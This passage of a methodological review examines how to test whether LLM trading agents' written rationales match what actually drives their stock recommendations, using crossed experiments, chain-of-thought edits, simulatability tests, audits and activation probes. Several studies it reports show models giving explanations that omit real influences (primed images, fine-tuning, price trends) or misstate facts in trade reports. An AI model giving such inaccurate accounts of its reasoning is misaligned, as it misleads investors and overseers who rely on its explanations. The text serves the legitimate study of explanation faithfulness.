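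None of the comparisons over the full period remains significant after correction for the number of set-ups, so any single figure may be due to chance. The pattern is still a good reason to distrust simple ablations. If a worthless forecast can change returns just by being in the prompt, deleting useful news can also change them for reasons unrelated to its content. Replacing the news with other news or with neutral text of the same length guards against this.

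### Inputs the model has reason to doubt

An edited prompt can describe an implausible situation, such as a stock that rises steadily through a month of profit warnings or falls after every piece of good news. A model may respond as if the data contain an error, or as if other investors know something the headlines leave out. Both responses are sensible, but they would count as indifference to news in the experiment.

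Even Wang's swapped news has this weakness. News can be swapped between companies in different industries, so a bank may receive a headline about a drug trial. The prompt lists each stock's sector, so a model that discounts such a headline is reading carefully. Swapping news within sectors would help, but it would also make the wrong news more similar to the right news.

Memorization causes a related problem in *Profit Mirage*, which tested the systems on edited versions of famous events from before GPT-4o's training cutoff. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two other models scored between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question, on recalling prices and market events from the same eighteen months. A model that has memorized Nvidia's real revenue may treat the edited figure as a mistake. It may also keep predicting a rise because it has memorized the real one.

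Li and colleagues offer further evidence of memory. Their five systems earned 50% to 72% less in the second half of 2024 than in the middle of 2021, although the market rose by about 13% in both periods. The drop fits their explanation, but with only one period on each side of the cutoff, a change in which stocks did well could have caused a similar drop. Running the same edits blind, and on events after the cutoff, would test this more directly.

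### What the correct response would be

A weak response to news can also be correct, because the price may already reflect the news. Suppose a profit warning lowers an analyst's estimate of a company's value by 5%, and the share price was fair before the warning. If the price hasn't moved, the analyst should sell. If it has fallen 5%, the analyst has no reason to trade, and if it has fallen 10%, the analyst should buy.

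The right answers in a crossed experiment therefore depend on whether the headline appeared before or after the price change. Suppose the model must answer "buy" or "sell", each headline justifies a price change of the same size as the one shown, and an analyst who considers the price fair picks an answer at random. Different investors would then produce these effects:

| Investor | Price effect (points) | News effect (points) |
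|---|---|---|
| Trend follower who ignores news | 100 | 0 |
| Analyst, headline published after the last price | 0 | 100 |
| Analyst, headline published before the price change | −50 | 50 |
| Investor who always buys | 0 | 0 |
| Model in the invented example | 60 | 10 |

In the third row, the analyst considers the price fair if it has risen after good news or fallen after bad news, and buys half the time in both cases. If the price rose despite bad news, the analyst considers it too high and never buys. If it fell despite good news, the analyst considers it a bargain and always buys. Averaging these shares of 50%, 50%, 0% and 100% gives a negative price effect and a news effect half the size of the one for fresh news.

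The test is cleanest when the headline is dated after the last price, because investors have not had time to react and any trend can be paired with any news. The price trend can still reasonably affect the recommendation. For example, an analyst who believes that prices continue to move for months after good results has a reason to prefer a rising stock. Researchers should therefore write down the answers they expect, and the time horizon those answers assume, before running the model.

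Wang built part of this standard into the test of 409 price falls after bad news. Before deciding whether to buy, the agent had to state how large a fall the news justified and compare that with the actual fall. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash judged almost every fall excessive and bought 96% of the stocks. Over the next 20 trading days, 47.0% of the stocks regained at least half of the fall, but 31.2% dropped a further 10%. A careful analyst could therefore have defended either answer in many cases.

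Buying after a price fall goes against the trend, but it isn't necessarily a response to the news. All 409 cases belong in one cell of the crossed experiment, the one with a falling price and bad news. An agent that buys in 96% of them may have learned that prices often recover, or it may buy almost anything. Showing it the same companies with rising prices and good news would help to separate these explanations.

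## Testing whether the stated reasons drive the recommendation

Agreement between a model's stated reasons and its trades doesn't show that the reasons mattered. If a model writes "earnings are growing" and then buys the stock, a rising share price could have led to both the sentence and the purchase.

### When words and trades agree

Ouyang and Sui compared what the traders in their simulated markets wrote with the trades they made. Each trader kept one text file of plans for later rounds and another of lessons from earlier rounds. A file scored 1 if it had more words about buying than about selling, −1 if it had more about selling, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much the traders' forecasts and orders changed when the score rose by 1.

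| Outcome | Plans | Plans, with controls for round and market | Lessons | Lessons, with the same controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, next period | 0.404 | 0.103 (not significant) | 0.855 | 0.449 |
| Expected return, next ten periods | 2.914 | 1.672 | 4.565 | 2.805 |
| Chance of being a net buyer in the next round | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

The expected returns are presumably in percentage points, since 2.914 would otherwise mean 291%. In the order results, a trader whose plans favoured buying was about 41 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer than one whose plans favoured selling.

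Ouyang and Sui conclude that the text is a "primary, causal driver" of the orders. Their regressions can't establish this because they omit past returns, which also predicted the traders' forecasts. Suppose price rises and falls are equally common, and plans favour buying 80% of the time after a rise and 20% of the time after a fall, and otherwise favour selling. Suppose the next order has the same odds but doesn't depend on the plan. Then 68% of traders who plan to buy will buy (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 32% of those who plan to sell. On the scale from −1 to 1, this gives a coefficient of 0.18, about the size that Ouyang and Sui found, even though the plan has no effect.

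Controlling for round and market doesn't solve the problem, because the price still rises and falls within each market. A better test would compare only traders in the same market and round, who have all seen the same prices. Every market had at least 20 traders, so the data for this should exist.

The plans may well have had some effect, since each trader's next prompt included them. Swapping the plans of two traders in the same market before their next order would measure that effect. Ouyang and Sui instead changed the traders' instructions. Telling them to chase momentum raised what seems to be the average market price from 17.0 to 22.3, and telling them to pay more attention to fundamentals lowered it to 15.4. This shows that instructions about momentum affect trading, but it doesn't show that the traders' own written reasons do.

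### Comparing mentions with measured effects

A more direct test compares how often a model's rationales name an input with how much that input changes the recommendation in a crossed experiment. In the invented example, the price effect was 60 points and the news effect was 10. Suppose 80% of the same model's rationales give earnings news as the main reason.

The share of mentions and the size of an effect are different quantities, but they can be compared if we assume that better news never turns a "buy" into a "sell". A 10-point effect then means that reversing the news changes 10% of the recommendations. So at least 70 of every 100 rationales give earnings news as the main reason for a rating that would have been the same with the opposite news. These rationales misstate how much weight the model gave to each input.

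Some of those 70 could be defended. When the price has risen and the news is good, either might be enough for a purchase, so changing only one makes no difference. Conflict cases help here too. The model in the example buys 80% of the stocks with a rising price and bad news, and a rationale that gives the news as the reason for those purchases can't be right.

Because mention counts also depend on the instructions, it is more informative to check whether the mentions pick out the right decisions. The researcher removes the news from each recorded prompt, asks for the decision again, and calculates

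$$D = P(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{news cited}) - P(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{news not cited})$$

If removing the news changes 40% of the decisions that cited it and 12% of those that didn't, the difference, *D*, is 28 percentage points, and the citations help identify which decisions depended on the news. If both figures are 12%, you can't tell from a citation whether the news mattered.

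Wang recorded trading agents' stated reasons and measured the effect of news on their purchases, which is close to the data this test needs. But Wang doesn't match the reasons to the effects for each decision, so it remains unclear whether the agents cited news when it had affected their orders.

### An image that changes the choice

A researcher can also add something to the prompt that affects the answer but isn't a valid reason for it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards particular answers this way in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that the models' written explanations generally didn't mention the bias.

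Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, ran a related experiment on investment choices with eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. In each of six rounds, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock paid $10 with a probability of 75%, and a bad one with a probability of 25%. The model didn't know which kind it had, but it could learn from the payments. After *n* payments, of which *k* were high, the correct probability that the stock is good is

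$$p = \frac{1}{1+3^{\,n-2k}}$$

The stock's expected payment is $10p - 5$ dollars, so it beats the bond only if *p* is above 0.8. Three high payments out of four are enough, since they give a *p* of 0.9, but one high payment gives only 0.75.

Before each choice, the model saw an image, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories the image brought to mind. The instructions said that the image had nothing to do with the investment. At the end of the round, after seeing the stock's payment, the model stated the probability that the stock was good.

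Ten volunteers had rated how positive each image was, and Zheng divided the images into ten groups by their average rating. Moving up one group raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the headline figure of 16.8 points, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is 15.1 points. The stated probability rose by 0.03 points per group, which was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the stated probabilities would have found them close to the correct ones and seen no sign that the images mattered.

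The order of the questions may explain part of this. The model stated its probability after the choice and the payment, when the image was further back in the conversation. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, more positive images raised it slightly but significantly. So when the models chose, they may have "known" the right probability less firmly than the title suggests. The images also influenced the GPT-5 models less than older ones.

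The experiment also doesn't test rationales directly, because the model could answer only "stock" or "bond". But it does show that a model can state a sensible assessment that doesn't account for its choice. The same could happen when an investor asks a chatbot about a stock after a cheerful or gloomy conversation.

Some influences aren't in the prompt. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o mini further on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, and the copy trained on negative ones chose it 42% of the time. Copies trained on positive and negative invented financial news chose it 59% and 34% of the time. These two copies also judged the same real headlines differently, with average investment scores of 0.20 and −0.41. If they had explained those scores, they would probably have quoted the headlines, and a reader comparing the two explanations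 could not have learned about the training.

### Editing the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened this text, inserted mistakes and reworded it to test whether the answer depends on it. The same edits would work for a stock rating. The researcher records the reasoning, changes it, gives it back to the model and asks only for the rating.

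| Edit to the reasoning | Rating if it depends on the text | Rating if it comes straight from the price data |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first sentence | Often changes | Stays the same |
| Replace "earnings are growing" with "earnings are shrinking" | Often changes | Stays the same |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Rewording serves as a control, because a model that reacts to any edit would change its rating even when the text is only reworded. As in other counterfactual tests, the researcher also needs repeated runs on the unedited text as a baseline.

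A misleading rationale can still pass this test. Suppose a rising price leads a model to write that "fundamentals remain strong", and the model then recommends the stock because of that sentence. Reversing the sentence would change the rating, so the written reason does affect the decision, even though it came from the price and not the accounts. To detect this, the researcher has to change the price history while keeping the accounts the same, and check whether the model's description of the accounts changes.

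A model may also ignore an edit for a good reason. If the prompt contains accounts that show rising earnings, a careful model should reject an inserted sentence that says earnings are shrinking. Its rating would then stay the same, and its reasoning would seem to have had no effect.

The test requires reasoning that comes before the rating, so it can't be used on Wang's agents, which give their reasons after their orders. The plan files in the simulated markets are better suited because they are written before the next order.

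In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) looked for warning signs before large losses in trading portfolios. When models wrote rationales, their texts and plans tended to become less varied before a loss. Xue also had versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude return only the target weight of each asset, which comes close to removing the reasoning altogether. Without rationales, this loss of variety could disappear from the text, but the target weights still contained useful information about the coming loss.

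So some of the information in a trading decision doesn't depend on a written explanation. But to test faithfulness, we need to know whether the models would have chosen the same weights with a rationale, and this result doesn't show that. Xue also gave models false reports about the risks they had taken, which could make them too cautious. Untrue text in a prompt can therefore change a portfolio, but these reports came from outside the model and weren't its own reasons. Lanham's edits could be applied in full to stock recommendations, but haven't been yet.

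### Predicting the answer to a changed case

A useful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this simulatability. In a test using stocks, a reader sees a recommendation and its rationale, then predicts the model's answer after one input changes.

In the invented example, the model recommends 90% of stocks with a rising price and good news, 80% with a rising price and bad news, and 30% with a falling price and good news. It has just recommended a stock with a rising price and good news. The table shows how often a reader would correctly predict the model's next answer after reading one of two rationales.

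| Change to the case | Rationale: "earnings news is good" | Rationale: "the price has risen" |
|---|---|---|
| The news turns bad | Predicts "sell", right 20% of the time | Predicts "buy", right 80% |
| The price falls instead of rising | Predicts "buy", right 30% | Predicts "sell", right 70% |
| Average | 25% | 75% |

The value of a rationale is the gain in accuracy over readers who saw only the recommendation:

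$$G = A_{\text{with rationale}} - A_{\text{without rationale}}$$

If readers are right half the time without a rationale, the rationale about earnings lowers their accuracy by 25 percentage points, while the rationale about the price raises it by 25 points.

The comparison group matters because a reader who expects every model to follow the trend would predict this one well regardless of its rationale. With 200 predictions in each group, *G* has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a gain of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance.

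A rationale can also help readers predict a model's decisions without describing what caused them. For example, a model might buy shares in popular technology companies because the prices have been rising, but give the reason as "This is a popular technology company." Readers could correctly predict a long series of purchases from that reason. They would only notice that it wasn't the cause once they had to predict what the model does when a popular company's shares fall.

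Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, used the model itself in place of the reader. In one task, seven models labelled tweets about financial news as bullish, bearish or neutral. In one version, each model then had to identify the words that had led to its label and change only those words, so that its answer would become a different, randomly chosen label. Finally, the model labelled the edited tweet, either in a new conversation or with the earlier conversation still in view.

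| Model | Reached the intended label, new conversation | Reached it with the earlier conversation in view | Share of the text changed in successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 4% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 82% | 66% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 72% | 98% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 97% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 85% | 99% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 64% | 77% | 40% |

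The last column gives the share of the text changed in edits that succeeded in a new conversation. High success rates are less impressive when this share is large. Llama 3.3 70B reached the intended label 93% of the time, but its successful edits changed 79% of the text. That shows it can write a bullish or bearish tweet, but not that it had identified the words behind its original label. Gemma 2 27B's result is more convincing because it succeeded 85% of the time and its successful edits changed only 18% of the text.

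Including the earlier conversation changed the results considerably, even though the tweet was the same. When it was included, four of the seven models reached the intended label more often, perhaps because the conversation contained that label. Llama 3.1 8B almost never reached it. When the models could edit the tweet freely, success ranged from 65% to 88% in a new conversation and from 35% to 100% with the earlier one included. Researchers should therefore ask for the new answer in a new conversation.

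Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested only open models with up to 70 billion weights, and labelling a tweet is a much simpler task than rating a company. The prompts contained no price history, so the models could not have relied on a price trend without mentioning it. A version for stocks would ask the model what change in the earnings or the price would reverse its recommendation, then make that change. For stock recommendations, both this version and the one with human readers remain proposals.

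### Auditing each reason against the record

The stated reasons can be checked against the available evidence without asking the model for new answers. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *AStockArena* for 13 models that traded ten Chinese stocks from March to June 2026. Each model made three decisions a day for 82 trading days, for a total of 3,198 across all models. The researchers focused their audit on the 1,070 occasions when a model made trades that they had labelled.

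Liu and colleagues applied eight checks and counted a gap when a check showed an error or the records didn't allow a clear judgment. They reported the rates for each model, and the shares below combine those rates.

| What the check compares | Trading occasions with a gap |
|---|---|
| Whether the model filed a valid report | 1% |
| The trade described in the report and the change in the account | 8% |
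| The trade the model requested and the change in the account | 7% |
| The system's confirmation and the change in the account | 5% |
| The facts cited, their sources and the direction of the trade | 34% |
| The report and the important facts available at the time | 50% |
| Statements about holdings, costs and profits, and the account records | 15% |
| Consecutive trades in the same stock, and the reasons for any change | 9% |

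Of the 1,070 occasions, 781 (73%) had at least one gap, with rates from 52% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two checks on evidence contributed most, with a gap in 66.7% of cases. Researchers confirmed an error in 63.4% of cases and couldn't reach a judgment in another 3.4%, so uncertain cases don't explain the high rate.

Some of the errors would be easy to miss. One report described a forecast profit as already earned. Another treated a stock's trading volume as proof that money had flowed into it. To find omissions, the annotators listed the important facts about a company before seeing the model's report or its trade, which made it harder to choose facts that would count against the model. A report could pass if it discussed an unfavorable fact and explained why it didn't change the decision.

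Two of the paper's authors did the initial labelling and agreed about 96% of the time. Two outside financial analysts helped settle the rest. Independent annotators would have been better. Each model also traded only once, in one market. But the error rates are so high that modest changes in the labels wouldn't alter the general result.

GPT-6 Sol, a newer model that Liu and colleagues later tested on the same market data, still had an evidence gap in 41 of its 96 trades. It had no gaps in its execution or its statements about the account.

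A model could pass every check without having used the reasons in its report. If a program picks stocks by momentum and a language model writes the supporting analysis, the report passes as long as it cites the accounts correctly, covers the important bad news and describes the trade accurately. The audit compares the report with the evidence, and neither shows how the trade was chosen.

A faithful rationale can also fail the check for omissions. "Buy, because it has gone up a lot" might be a complete account of the decision, but the check would flag it for omitting every important fact about the business. That is a reasonable criticism of the decision, since an investor would want to know that the model had ignored a large loss, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is false.

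Liu and colleagues also recalculated each portfolio without the trades flagged for evidence gaps. The average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. But removing the same number of randomly chosen purchases and sales raised it by 5.3 points on average, and the 8.9-point rise was within the range that chance would produce. Some risk-adjusted measures of return improved more than random removal could easily explain, so the flagged trades may have been somewhat worse than the others. Even if they were, a badly supported trade can lose money whether or not the reasons in the model's report drove it.

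### Looking inside the model

The most direct way to find the cause of a recommendation would be to examine the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that it computes while processing a prompt. A simple test starts with the four prompts of the crossed experiment. Let $h_{RG}$ be the average activation at one layer for prompts with a rising price and good news, $h_{FB}$ the average for a falling price and bad news, and so on. The direction that separates rising from falling prices is

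$$v = \frac{h_{RG}+h_{RB}}{2} - \frac{h_{FG}+h_{FB}}{2}$$

Good and bad news appear equally often on both sides, so the average effect of the news cancels out.

Finding such a direction shows that the model has registered the price trend, but not that it uses it. The researcher therefore has to intervene by adding or subtracting a multiple of *v* while the model processes an unchanged prompt:

$$h' = h - c\,v$$

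If subtracting *v* turns "buy" into "sell" although the prompt still shows a rising price and good earnings, the recommendation depends on something that *v* represents. A rationale that mentions only earnings would then be incomplete. But *v* may represent general optimism instead of price momentum, because people write positively about shares that have risen. If subtracting *v* also made the model's answers about films or restaurants more negative, *v* would be too broad to count as a momentum signal.

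A sparse autoencoder is another way to find such directions. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features from a large collection. Researchers then label each feature by the texts in which it is active. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) applied this method to economic questions in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that Chen and colleagues could steer a model's answers along dimensions such as risk aversion and optimism.

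Neither of those is price momentum. Even a feature for technical analysis in general wouldn't be specific enough, since traders also use technical indicators to bet on reversals. To isolate momentum, researchers would need to show that a feature responds to rising prices and not to good news, and that changing it alters the recommendation.

Xue also examined activations, but looked for signs of coming losses and used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. The main trading agents ran on commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose activations aren't available to outside researchers. Xue's other measurements use the agents' texts, plans and positions. The paper makes no claim about the agents' internal states and therefore doesn't isolate a momentum signal in them either.

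Output probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, and they can reveal an influence that the rationale leaves out. Gao and colleagues, the economists who retrained Qwen to extrapolate less, used them to detect memory of past events. They gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of memory is

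$$L = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The share price rose by as much as 318% that day after news of a government loan. If the model had read a headline about the loan and predicted a rise, its rationale would presumably have cited the loan. That reason would be true and relevant, but the model might have made the same prediction from memory.

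Gao and colleagues then tested whether headline-based forecasts were more accurate where the model remembered more. With *F* for the forecast and *R* for the next day's return, they estimated

$$R = a + bF + cL + d\,(F \times L) + e$$

A positive *d* means that the forecast predicts returns better when *L* is high. A one-standard-deviation increase in *L* strengthened the relation between forecast and return by about 32%. The effect disappeared after the training cutoff. This fits the memory explanation, but *L* also falls almost to zero after the cutoff, so it varies little and an effect would be hard to detect.

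The method can detect memory because a prompt with only a name and a date removes every other source of information about the outcome. It can't detect a model that follows the price trend, since following the trend requires no memory of what happened next.
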